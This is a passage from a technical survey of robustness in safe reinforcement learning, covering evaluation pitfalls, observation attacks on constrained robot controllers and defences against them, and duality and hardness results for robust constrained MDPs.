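Even in this comparison, the constraint test and the disturbance test mostly covered different methods. The safety filter and the safety layer were tested only on constraints, and the agent trained against adversaries was tested only on disturbances. GP-MPC and PPO were tested on both. The comparison did not test a safety layer under attack, although the package made that possible.

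Some later tests do measure cost under a deliberate disturbance. Xu and colleagues mention one from 2022, a set of mobile robot tasks that Liu and colleagues built for their work on attacked observations. Two papers from 2026 put together their own tests to evaluate new methods:

- *TCRL* (2026) disturbs a constrained agent's observations, both with perturbations that are linked from one step to the next and with perturbations that are independent.
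- *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes eight speed-limit tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and three ordinary locomotion tasks, and adds an adversary that tries either to make the agent break its constraint or to stop it from achieving its goal. The paper reports both return and cost.

These tests measure the right quantities, but each paper uses its own disturbance. An agent with a cost of 10 against one adversary is not necessarily safer than an agent with a cost of 20 against another.

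### Average cost and the worst episode

Even when a paper measures both return and cost, averaging the cost over episodes can hide failures. Suppose an agent runs for 100 episodes with a cost limit of 25. Its cost is 10 in 90 of them and 150 in the other 10, where an attacker succeeds. The average cost is 24, so the agent passes. Reporting the highest cost of any episode, or the share of episodes above 25, would reveal the problem.

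The cost per step over all of training has the same weakness. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady run, and that a bad start can have little effect on the average over a long run. For example, an agent with a cost of 50 in each of its first 1,000 episodes and 10 in each of the next 9,000 averages 14 per episode, well within the limit, even though it exceeded the limit in 1,000 episodes.

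Averaging across tasks can introduce another error. Ray and colleagues count any cost below the limit as zero violation before averaging, so a very safe result on one task cannot cancel a violation on another. Ji and colleagues summarise one of their comparisons by dividing average relative return by average relative cost. By this measure, an agent with a return of 0.3 and a cost of 0.3 scores 1.0, while an agent with a return of 0.8 and a cost of 1.0 scores 0.8. Both are within the limit, so the second should rank higher.

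### Episodes that end at the first violation

In Safety Gym, the episode continues after a robot enters a dangerous area, and the robot keeps accumulating cost. Other tasks end the episode instead. For example, one version of the cart-pole task in safe-control-gym gives the agent a reward of 1 for every step the pole is upright and ends the episode when the pole passes its angle limit.

If that angle limit is the safety constraint, an episode's total cost can never exceed 1. The average cost is then the share of episodes with a violation, and every agent would meet a threshold of 25. An agent that fails at step 10 has the same cost as one that fails at step 900.

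Episodes that end early also make robustness scores ambiguous. Suppose a walker earns 1 point per step at full speed and an undisturbed episode lasts 1,000 steps. A return of 500 under attack could mean that it walked at half speed for all 1,000 steps, or that it walked at full speed and fell after 500, ending the episode. If a paper reports only the return, readers can't distinguish between these outcomes.

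### Random noise in place of an attacker

Random errors largely cancel out over the steps of an episode, as they do across the pixels of an image. Suppose a robot's cost sensor has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the error in the total has a standard deviation of only $0.3\sqrt{1000}\approx 9.5$. Averaging over a batch of 30 episodes reduces this to about 1.7, so an agent that learns from the batch still gets a fairly accurate estimate of its cost.

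An attacker who lowered every reading by 0.3 would reduce the total by 300, so a robot that was unsafe on 325 of its 1,000 steps would appear to be exactly at its limit of 25. The random noise has the same typical size at each step as the attack, but passing the test with random noise provides almost no evidence about safety under the attack.

### An attacker trained on a different agent

A learned attacker exploits the weaknesses of the agent it was trained against. Suppose an attacker trained against agent A reduces A's return from 100 to 40, but reduces agent B's only to 90. Agent B may be more robust, or it may have different weaknesses that an attacker trained against B would exploit. Reusing one attacker for every agent therefore favours the agents it was not trained against.

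Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking methods by how each agent scores against the adversary from its own training. Those adversaries may have different powers. On HalfCheetah, they found that an agent trained with Tessler and colleagues' blended actions scored 10,990 against its own adversary, while an agent trained with Pinto and colleagues' method scored −74 against its own. Yet the second agent had a slightly better worst case when both were tested on the same grid of changed masses and friction.

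A fairer test trains a new attacker against each finished agent, with the same perturbation budget and amount of training. Testing a constrained agent requires both a performance adversary and a safety adversary, because the performance adversary alone would not show that the car with two routes can break its crash limit.

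## What happens when the constraint itself is attacked

A constrained agent can respect its limit in every undisturbed test and then break it when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. Liu and colleagues studied how far small changes to an agent's observations can push it toward or past its limit, and tested whether training can prevent this. Their 2022 paper introduced the term "tempting" for problems where an agent can earn more reward by breaking the limit.

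### Why the best safe policy has no margin

A tempting policy, such as always taking the fast route in the car example, earns more reward than the best safe policy. It must break the limit, because otherwise it would be the best safe policy.

A short argument explains why the best safe policy of a tempting problem uses its whole cost allowance, as the car's does. Suppose that it had a cost return of only 0.03 under a limit of 0.05, while a tempting policy had a cost return of 0.10. An agent could toss a biased coin before each run and follow the tempting policy with probability

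$$\alpha=\frac{0.05-0.03}{0.10-0.03}\approx 0.29.$$

Its cost return would be exactly 0.05, and it would earn more reward than the supposedly best safe policy, which is a contradiction. The proof works only if the agent can remember the coin toss, but Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold without this memory in most environments.

### When a higher reward is a bad sign

An attack that raises an agent's reward can be as dangerous as one that raises its cost. In the earlier two-junction example, half of the car's trips pass through A and half through B. The best policy always takes the slow route at A and takes the fast route at B with probability 8/9. Suppose the slow route earns 6 at both junctions and an attacker can make either junction look like the other.

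| Attack | What the car does | Average reward | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Slow at A, mostly fast at B | 9.56 | 0.05 |
| A looks like B | Mostly fast at both | 11.33 | 0.09 |
| B looks like A | Slow at both | 6.00 | 0.01 |

An attacker can lower the car's reward by making B look like A, but this also makes the car safer. Making A look like B raises the reward and nearly doubles the crash probability. An operator who monitored only the reward would see it rise and have no reason to investigate.

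Liu and colleagues prove that any attack that makes an optimal constrained agent earn more reward than it does undisturbed also makes it violate the safety constraint, because no behaviour that satisfies the constraint can earn more than the optimum. The proof does not cover agents that training has left short of the optimum, because they may be able to earn more without becoming unsafe.

"On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations" defines an attack as effective if it raises the cost return, and stealthy if it does not lower the reward. An attack that makes the reward unusually high also counts as stealthy, because operators usually set alarms only for poor performance. For example, they might investigate a self-driving car that arrives late, but probably not one that arrives early. Speed and progress are also easy to monitor throughout a trip, while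 a safety signal may appear only when the car hits something.

### Attacks on six robot tasks

The experiments used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") and two tasks. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle, but part of the circle lies outside the permitted area.

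The standard agent was PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and the PID update rule, trained with a cost limit of 5. An attacker could change each number in the agent's observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the other robots. Liu and colleagues trained each agent with five random seeds and tested every trained agent for 50 episodes under each attack.

They designed one attack to raise cost and another to raise reward. The table shows the standard agent's average reward and cost per episode.

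| Task | No attack: reward, cost | Cost-raising attack: reward, cost | Reward-raising attack: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184.0 | 625, 184.1 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 0.0 | 340, 79.0 | 359, 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 693, 65.6 | 714, 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 1.3 | 248, 38.6 | 296, 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 4.6 | 153, 24.1 | 122, 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 4.5 | 186, 67.4 | 232, 80.6 |

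A Car-Run episode lasts 200 steps, so a cost of 184 means the car was unsafe on about 92% of them. The car's reward also rose by 11%. The reward-raising attack caused clearly more harm than the cost-raising attack on three tasks and about as much on two.

The reward-raising attack was less stealthy than the theory might suggest. It raised the reward on four tasks but lowered it by a third on Car-Circle and by more than four-fifths on Drone-Circle. An operator would probably have noticed both drops. The attack relies on learned estimates of future reward, so the observations it chooses do not always raise the reward.

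The low costs on Drone-Circle may also be misleading, because a drone that fails early has less time to accumulate cost. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, later attacked an agent that Liu and colleagues had released for this task. As they increased the attack budget from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264. The share of episodes that ended early also rose, from 4% to 94%, which lowered the total cost per episode at larger budgets.

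An ordinary robustness test could have missed the danger. On the four tasks where Liu and colleagues report an attack designed to lower reward, the standard agent lost between 12% and 57% of its reward, but its average cost never exceeded 1.2. Another common attack from robust reinforcement learning, which changes the agent's action as much as possible, left the cost on Car-Run at 0.04, while random noise of the same size raised it to 16.7. The largest change in action may not make the agent less safe, and a robot that runs badly may be too slow to break the speed limit. The action-changing attack did raise the cost seriously on some other tasks, including Drone-Run, where it reached 48.

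### A low cost can hide a small margin

In theory, the best safe policy is fragile because it incurs as much cost as the limit allows. The trained agents stayed below the limit, but this did not always protect them. On Car-Run, the average cost without an attack was 0.16 under a limit of 5, yet slightly altering the observations throughout each episode made the car unsafe on most steps.

A likely explanation is that the cost does not measure how close the robot is to danger. Suppose the cost is 1 on every step where the robot exceeds 1.5 metres per second, and 0 otherwise. A robot that runs at 1.49 for 200 steps has a total cost of 0, which leaves its whole cost budget unused even though it is almost at the speed limit. If false readings keep it running at 1.51 instead, its total cost rises to 200.

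This would also explain why the problem is not specific to one training algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested three other constrained algorithms on the two car tasks, and all of them became unsafe under attack. With CVPO, the cost on Car-Circle rose from 0.02 to 98. With SAC-Lagrangian, encouraging more random actions during training did not make the agent more robust.

Teams of agents have the same weakness. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked six agents that jointly controlled simulated robotic hands. Without an attack, a team trained with one algorithm had a reward of 619 and a cost of 0. Attacking the observations of three of the six agents raised the reward slightly to 627 and the cost to 21. Random noise left the cost at 0.

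In most of these tests, attacks aimed directly at cost did more harm than attacks aimed at reward. In a running task, however, the reward-raising attack did more harm with all four training algorithms, so testing a team against only one kind of attack could miss the worse result. Zhu and colleagues suggest that operators monitor cost as well as reward, and look for differences between predicted and actual cost.

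### Training the agent to resist

Liu and colleagues first tried the smoothness penalty, which Zhang and colleagues had developed to protect reward. The penalty discourages the agent from changing its action when its observation changes slightly.

They also trained agents against their two attacks. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the agent while the attack alters its observations.
2. Use the resulting rewards and costs to update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier.
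3. Update the attack to suit the new policy, and increase its budget a little until it reaches the full size.

The attack's strength increases gradually during training because a strong attack at the start could keep the agent from exploring. The goal is a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its cost return within the limit when attacked.

If the final policy meets the limit under the strongest possible cost-raising attack, it also does so under every other attack within the budget. This guarantee requires the true worst attack, but the experiments used an approximation based on learned estimates of future cost.

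The next table shows the reward without an attack, followed by the cost under whichever of the two attacks did more harm.

| Task | Standard | Smoothness penalty | Trained against cost-raising attack | Trained against reward-raising attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 184.1 | 534, 13.8 | 506, 0.0 | 498, 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 79.0 | 339, 52.4 | 263, 13.5 | 226, 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 120.7 | 700, 122.7 | 615, 5.3 | 596, 1.6 |
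| Car-Circle | 447, 89.2 | 436, 126.3 | 270, 9.0 | 275, 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707, 24.1 | 600, 72.8 | 310, 11.2 | 358, 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 80.6 | 198, 82.2 | 122, 9.0 | 123, 5.7 |

The smoothness penalty helped a lot on Car-Run and somewhat on Drone-Run. On the other four tasks, the penalised agent's worst cost was at least as high as the standard agent's. Training with random noise gave no protection on Car-Run, where the cost under attack was still 184.

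Training against an attack worked much better, but it lowered the undisturbed reward. On Car-Run, training against the cost-raising attack removed almost all of the cost and lowered the undisturbed reward by about a tenth. The undisturbed reward fell by 40% on Car-Circle, from 447 to 270, and by more than half on Drone-Circle.

Under the cost-raising attack, the Car-Run agent's reward rose from 506 to 553, close to the standard agent's 561, and its cost stayed at zero. The agent had apparently learned to leave a safety margin for the attack, which would explain its lower reward when there was no attack.

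The protection was also incomplete. Agents trained against the cost-raising attack had an average cost above the training limit of 5 on five of the six tasks when they faced the reward-raising attack. Agents trained against the reward-raising attack had a lower worst cost on those five tasks, but it was still above 5 on three of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training helps because an agent seeking reward tends to move towards tempting policies, and it learns to avoid them when trained against the reward-raising attack.

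They also combined the two ideas by applying the smoothness penalty to the false observations from their own attacks. This sometimes stopped the agent from learning. With the reward-raising attack, the agent earned less than 1 point on Drone-Run and Ant-Circle. They argue that the attack finds observations where the agent would act in a more rewarding way, and the penalty then trains the agent to act there as it does in less rewarding states, which works against the search for reward.

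Attacking an agent while it collects training data may also be too expensive or dangerous outside simulation. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) raises this concern and proposes a method that learns only from undisturbed data. Another later defence, *TCRL*, trains a network to estimate the worst-case cost.

### How much harm the theory allows

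Liu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the cost of a safe policy under attack. It depends on how sharply the policy reacts to its observations. If an observation changes by $\epsilon$, the policy's action probabilities may change by at most $L\epsilon$, measured by total variation distance. The number $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant. Let $c_{\max}$ be the largest cost of a single step, and $p$ the largest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. If the policy respects the threshold $d$ without an attack, its cost return under attack is at most

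$$d+2L\epsilon\,c_{\max}\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The last bracket reflects how much future cost a single wrong action could cause. The middle bracket adds this up over the whole run, and its second term covers the possibility that wrong actions lead the agent into states it would not otherwise visit.

Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and $p = 0.1$. The bound then allows the cost return to exceed the threshold by

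$$0.1\times(100+1980)\times(0.1+99)\approx 20{,}600.$$

With a cost of at most 1 per step, the cost return cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the bound gives no information about this agent. With the other numbers unchanged, the bound would be informative only if the budget were below about 0.0025.

Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the extra cost it allows shrinks to zero when the attack does. But a bound with this property can still be far too high for any attack of realistic size. The factor of 4 is also larger than necessary. Their own proof supports a factor of 2, but this lowers the figure only to about 10,800. Zhu and colleagues have the factor of 2 in a similar bound for teams, where the harm allowed grows at least with the square of the number of agents under attack.

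Liu and colleagues also read the formula as a reason for agents to avoid unsafe states, which would lower $p$. In this example, lowering $p$ from 0.1 to 0 changes the last bracket only from 99.1 to 99, so the formula gives little support to this otherwise sensible advice.

Smoothness has a larger effect in the formula. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a related bound on how much return an attack can take away:

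$$\frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D,$$

where $\bar D$ is the average change in action probabilities that the attack causes. (This corrects the constant in the original bound by Zhang and colleagues, which differs by about 1% when $\gamma = 0.99$.) The same argument applies to cost if $c_{\max}$ replaces $r_{\max}$. A policy that hardly reacts to small changes in its observations is therefore hard to push towards danger, and the smoothness penalty ought to protect constraints too. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, guaranteeing that an attack adds no more than 5 to the cost return would require $\bar D$ to be at most 0.00025. A penalty that makes the policy only moderately smooth may help or may not, and the theory does not settle which.

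### A later test that favoured the penalty

The attacks by Liu and colleagues used information from inside the agent, such as its learned estimates of reward and cost. Fan and colleagues studied a "black-box" attacker, who cannot see inside the agent. Their attacker had 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and could practise in a simulator of the same task.

This was enough to do considerable harm. They attacked agents that Liu and colleagues had released for four of the six tasks, and another agent in a driving simulator. At the largest budget, the average cost on Car-Circle rose from 1.1 to 125 over 300 steps. In the driving simulator, the agent went from an average of 0.01 steps above the speed limit per episode to 11.9, while its reward fell by only 4%. The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. Recordings of a different safe agent worked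 about as well as recordings of the agent under attack.

Fan and colleagues also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, where they altered the processed camera and motion data that reached its policy. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, compared with none of 20 runs without an attack and none of 5 with random noise.

They then used an attack budget of 0.10 against the defended agents that Liu and colleagues had released. The table shows the average cost per episode.

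| Training method | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Against cost-raising attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Against reward-raising attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Smoothness penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty with cost-raising attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty with reward-raising attack | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded (almost no reward) |

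The ranking is almost the reverse of the one Liu and colleagues found. All the penalised agents in the table had a lower cost than the standard agent. Training against an attack helped on Car-Circle, gave mixed results on Drone-Circle and appeared to hurt on Drone-Run. The penalty also lowered the undisturbed reward, in one case from 1,137 to 553 on Drone-Run.

### Why the two studies may disagree

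The size of the attack is probably an important part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues trained and tested with the same budget, 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone. Fan and colleagues used a budget of 0.10, twice the car's training budget and four times the drone's. An agent that has learned to leave room for one size of disturbance may have no protection against a larger one. A smoother policy may do better, because the penalty makes it react less to changes in its observations without teaching it to rely on a margin of a particular size.

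On Drone-Run, the standard agent's cost of 65.6 also makes it look safer than it was, because the black-box attack was weak against it. In a separate test with the same budget, random noise alone raised its cost to 129, and a version of the attack with access to the agent's policy raised it to 267. The costs of 108 and 210 for the agents trained against attacks therefore do not show that their training made them less safe, but in episodes of at most 300 steps, costs that high do show that it had not made them safe at this budget.

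The attackers' knowledge differed too. A black-box attacker has to practise on a substitute for the agent, and its attack relies on the real agent reacting the same way. This may be less likely with a smoother agent. When Fan and colleagues gave their attacker access to the policy of the best penalised agent on Car-Circle, the agent's cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5. But Liu and colleagues had measured a cost of about 91 for the same training method with half the budget, so access to the policy can explain only a small part of the difference. Liu and colleagues' attack also used the agent's estimates of future cost, which may have made it stronger.

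Chance may explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues averaged over five trained agents for each method, while Fan and colleagues tested one. Penalised agents varied widely in the original experiments. On Ant-Run, for example, agents trained with the penalty and the cost-raising attack had an average reward of 383 with a standard deviation of 257. A single agent could easily perform much better or worse than is typical for its method.

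A wider range of attackers could change the ranking again. Andam and colleagues, who studied reward rather than cost, trained 2,328 attackers against each method on each of three simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, one of their defended agents kept a return of 4,681 against the best attacker from one family, but only 3,728 against the best from another. Neither study of attacked constraints tried nearly as many attackers, so the true worst-case costs may be higher than those in the two tables.

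Finally, some agents may resist attacks because they are cautious, whatever their training method. Fan and colleagues tested Car-Run agents trained with FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, and no defence. These agents drove more slowly than the standard agent and earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853. They had no cost at attack budgets up to 0.10. At 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the standard agent. The penalised agent on Drone-Run, which earned about half the usual reward and had no cost, may have been safe for the same reason. But slower agents are not always safe. The FOCOPS agents that Liu and colleagues trained for Car-Run also earned less than the standard agent, yet attacks with a budget of only 0.05 raised their cost from 0 to about 27.

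## Why constraints and worst-case models are hard to solve together

None of the defences against attacked observations came with a useful guarantee. Satisfying constraints under a worst-case model is hard even for a planner that knows the whole uncertainty set and can list every state, with no attacker to train and no neural network to protect. Several published guarantees for solving this joint problem turned out to be wrong.

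### Two worst cases in one problem

The goal in a robust constrained MDP is to maximize worst-case return while keeping worst-case cumulative cost within a threshold. Each worst case is taken separately over the possible models, so the model that gives the lowest return may differ from the one that gives the highest cost. In the car example with three road conditions, the constrained policy has its lowest reward, 5.11, in the traffic jam and its highest crash probability, 0.10, on the slippery road.

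This undermines the Lagrangian method, which depends on merging reward and cost into a single reward, $r-\lambda c$. Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that worst-case values do not combine this way. Suppose each crash has a penalty of 10. Combining the car's worst-case reward with its worst-case cost gives $5.11 - 10\times 0.10 = 4.11$, but no single road produces this number. A robust planner that used the merged reward would pick the jam as the worst road and calculate $5.11 - 10\times 0.014 = 4.97$, so it would underestimate the danger.

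The linear programme for constrained MDPs fails for a related reason, because it uses one occupancy measure for both reward and cost. In the robust problem, a policy has one occupancy measure under the worst model for reward and another under the worst model for cost, and these worst models change with the policy. Wang and colleagues constructed an example where the set of worst-case occupancy measures is not convex, so a mixture of two of them may not be the worst-case occupancy measure of any policy. The standard proof of strong duality requires this set to be convex.

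Taking the worst case separately for reward and crash probability preserves strong duality when there is only one decision, as in the car example. On each road, both quantities are linear in the probability of taking the fast route. The worst-case reward is the minimum of several linear functions, so it is concave, and the worst-case crash probability is the maximum, so it is convex. That is enough for strong duality here, but it can fail when an agent faces the same choice repeatedly.

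### A gap that no price can close

Ma and colleagues constructed a two-state problem where strong duality fails. One can picture it as a robot that is either working or charging. Each working step earns a reward of 1, and each charging step adds 1 to a charging total. A working robot can continue or try to dock. Docking fails with probability $p$, in which case the robot keeps working. If docking succeeds, the robot charges for one step and then goes back to work.

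The robot starts at work, the discount factor is 0.5, and $p$ may be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. The constraint requires the expected discounted charging total to be at least a set level, here 1/9. This works like a maximum on cost with the sign reversed.

Let $q$ be the probability that the robot tries to dock at each working step. The worst case for reward is $p=0.25$, because the robot then leaves work most often. The worst case for charging is $p=0.75$, because most attempts fail. The formulas that Ma and colleagues derive give worst-case values of

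$$J_r=\frac{1}{0.5+0.1875\,q}\qquad\text{and}\qquad J_u=\frac{0.125\,q}{0.5+0.0625\,q},$$

where $J_u$ is the charging total.

| Policy | Worst-case reward | Worst-case charging |
|---|---|---|
| Never dock ($q=0$) | 2 | 0 |
| Dock with probability 8/17 | 1.700 | 0.111 |
| Always try to dock ($q=1$) | 1.455 | 0.222 |

The policy with $q=8/17$ meets the requirement exactly, and it is the best single policy that does so.

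The dual problem adds the charging constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, so the robot maximises $J_r+\lambda(J_u-1/9)$. For every $\lambda$, either never docking or always trying to dock attains the maximum. This maximum is smallest at $\lambda = 27/11\approx 2.45$, where both policies have a value of $19/11\approx 1.727$. The duality gap is therefore $19/11-17/10=3/110$, or about 0.027.

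The gap is small, but it changes what a Lagrangian method can find. The best single policy meets the requirement exactly, so the constraint term in the Lagrangian is zero and the policy's value is 1.700 for any multiplier. But for every multiplier, one of the two extreme policies, never charging or charging twice as much as needed, has a value of at least 1.727. The best single policy therefore never maximizes the Lagrangian, and an algorithm that found the exact optimum for each multiplier would switch between the two extremes.

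Eliminating $q$ from the two formulas shows where the gap comes from:

$$J_r=\frac{2-J_u}{1+J_u}.$$

The first small increase in guaranteed charging reduces reward by three times as much, because the robot leaves work three times as readily in the worst case for reward as in the worst case for charging. Further increases reduce reward by less, and the average loss over the whole range is 2.45 units of reward per unit of charging. When the loss per unit is greatest at the start, combining the policies at the two extremes is better than choosing one in between.

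If $p$ is known, the duality gap disappears. Every step is either work or charging, and both totals are computed in the same model, so they always add up to 2 and $J_r = 2-J_u$ is a straight line. The best reward is $2-1/9\approx 1.889$, and a Lagrange multiplier of 1 gives the same value.

A single coin flip at the start of the run also closes the gap. Suppose the robot never docks if the coin lands heads and always tries to dock if it lands tails. Its worst-case charging total is half of 2/9, or 1/9. Its worst-case reward is the average of 2 and 16/11, or about 1.727, which equals the dual value. Flipping a new coin at every working step is not equivalent, because the robot then follows one intermediate policy throughout.

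This works in general because the same model must apply to every policy in the mixture, so it can do no more damage than a separate worst-case model for each policy would. The worst-case reward of a mixture is therefore at least the average of its policies' worst-case rewards, and its worst-case cost is at most the average of their worst-case costs. As Ma and colleagues explain, Zhengfei Zhang and colleagues used this to prove strong duality in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024), which considers distributions over deterministic policies, with one policy drawn at the start of each round. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of policies. The coin has a practical drawback, since on half of all runs the robot never charges.

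Ma and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a required charging level of 1 and report a gap of 21/22. These figures cannot be right, because the worst-case charging total never exceeds 2/9, and reaching 1 would require the robot to dock with a probability of 8. The theorem is still correct, since their formulas give a positive gap for every level strictly between 0 and 2/9.

### Following the gradient of two worst cases

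Researchers can still use a Lagrangian method to look for a good policy when there is a duality gap. Two such methods from 2020 estimated worst-case values and then applied an ordinary policy update. Wang and colleagues objected that these updates did not account for how the worst-case model changes with the policy, so they might not improve the policy.

Their own robust primal-dual method uses the true gradient of the Lagrangian. Each round has two steps:

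1. Raise $\lambda$ if the policy breaks the constraint in its worst case, and lower it otherwise. A small extra term pulls $\lambda$ towards zero to make the updates more stable.
2. Move the policy in the direction that most increases worst-case reward plus $\lambda$ times worst-case constraint value, with each gradient taken under its own worst model.

The best multiplier is provably at most $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, where $\zeta$ is the slack of some safe policy. The method also provably converges to a stationary point, where gradient updates no longer change the policy, and the resulting policy meets the constraint under every model in the set. The proof does not show that the policy's reward is close to the best possible.

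In their 2024 paper, Kitamura and colleagues showed that a gradient method can stop at a poor stationary point. Their example has two actions and two transition models, and the method minimises the worst-case objective cost plus the worst-case constraint cost, with a multiplier of 1 on the constraint. If the agent always takes action 2, its worst objective cost occurs under the first model and its worst constraint cost under the second. Shifting a little probability to action 1 lowers the objective cost and raises the constraint cost by the same amount. The two gradients cancel and the method stops, even though always taking action 1 would give a lower total cost.

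A slight change to the example makes this point a strict local minimum, so that every small change to the policy makes the total worse. For any discount factor, there is a problem of this kind where the local minimum exceeds the true minimum by at least

$$\frac{3\gamma}{16(1-\gamma)}.$$

This is about 1.69 when $\gamma=0.9$, costs are at most 1 per step, and the objective cost can total at most 10. Knowing the optimal multiplier does not help either, because the multiplier in the example is already optimal for some threshold.

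### An algorithm and its erratum

Kitamura and colleagues tried to avoid the cancellation by never adding the two gradients. They used the epigraph form, which turns the objective into one more constraint. Their algorithm guesses the best achievable objective cost and checks whether any policy can achieve it while meeting all the constraints. For each policy, it measures how far the objective exceeds the guess and how far each cost exceeds its threshold, then adjusts the policy to reduce the largest excess. If it can bring the largest excess down to zero, it lowers the guess, and otherwise it raises it. Each round halves the range of possible best costs, so if the best cost is between 0 and 10, eleven rounds locate it to within 0.005.

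The paper presented this as the first method proven to find near-optimal solutions to robust constrained MDPs. The method was supposed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum using a number of policy evaluations roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$. The guarantee depended on a theorem that every stationary point of the largest excess is a global minimum, so that gradient steps always lead to one.

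An erratum now withdraws both the theorem and the guarantee. The error concerns ties, where two models or two constraints are equally bad for the current policy. Each has its own gradient, and the method may follow any average of them. The proof assumed that if each gradient shows room for improvement, every average does too. The erratum's counterexample uses −1 and 1, which are both nonzero but average to zero. The cancellation that the epigraph form was meant to prevent can therefore still occur whenever there is a tie.

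The 2024 proof was an attempt to repair an earlier one. In 2023, Qiuhao Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed a similar result for robust MDPs without constraints, but one step of their proof bounded a positive quantity by a negative one. Kitamura and colleagues noticed the error and offered a replacement argument, which also failed.

### A trap with two models

The theorem might still have been true with a different proof. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, ruled this out with a small counterexample that has no constraints at all. It has three states, which can be called left, right and toll, and two transition models:

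- In the first model, action 1 takes the agent to left from either side, or keeps it there. Action 2 keeps the agent in right, but sends it from left to toll, which costs 1 and leads to right.
- The second model is the same with left and right swapped.

The agent starts in the states left and right with probability 0.45 each and in toll with probability 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it always takes action 1, it settles on one side and incurs a cost only if it started in toll, so its worst-case cost is 0.1. If it always takes action 2, it also incurs a cost one step after starting on the wrong side, so its cost is $0.1+0.45\times 0.9=0.505$.

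An agent that always takes action 2 should switch to action 1, but switching gradually would first raise its worst-case cost above the current 0.505. Taking action 1 just 1% of the time in both states raises the cost to about 0.58. Taking each action half of the time raises it to about 1.94, because action 1 keeps returning the agent to the side where action 2 has a high cost. Always taking action 2 is therefore a strict local minimum. The 2026 paper proves that gradient descent started there with a sufficiently small step size never changes any action probability by more than three times the step size.

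The uncertainty set in this example isn't rectangular, because Nature has to choose the same model for both sides. Rectangularity would remove the trap in an unconstrained problem, but it is not enough in a constrained one, because the epigraph method minimises the worst of several costs and Nature cannot choose a different cost function in each state.

### How hard the problem is

The 2026 paper also proved that some versions of the problem are NP-hard, so the difficulty is not specific to gradient methods. No algorithm can solve every instance of these versions in polynomial time unless P = NP. The results hold for any fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 and concern stationary policies, including randomised ones.

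| Task | Transition models | Costs | Hard for errors $\varepsilon$ below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case cost | A finite set, not necessarily rectangular | One known function | $\dfrac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}$ |
| Find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case cost | A finite $(s,a)$-rectangular set | The worst of a finite list of functions | $\dfrac{\gamma^2}{2(2-\gamma)}$ |
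| Decide whether any policy meets every constraint | An $(s,a)$-rectangular set | One function per constraint | Not applicable |

With $\gamma=0.9$, the two limits are about 3.6 and 0.37, while a total cost can be at most 10. In the first setting, even a very rough approximation is therefore hard to find. Earlier work had shown that when the uncertainty set has no structure, even calculating the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard. In these settings, that calculation is easy, but finding a good policy is hard.

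The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a control problem. A 3-SAT puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". The task is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause, which is a standard NP-hard problem. The control problem has one state for each clause and one for each variable:

1. Nature sends the agent to a clause.
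2. The agent picks one of the three variables in that clause and moves to its state.
3. At the variable's state, the agent chooses "true" or "false" and stays there, paying a cost at every step.

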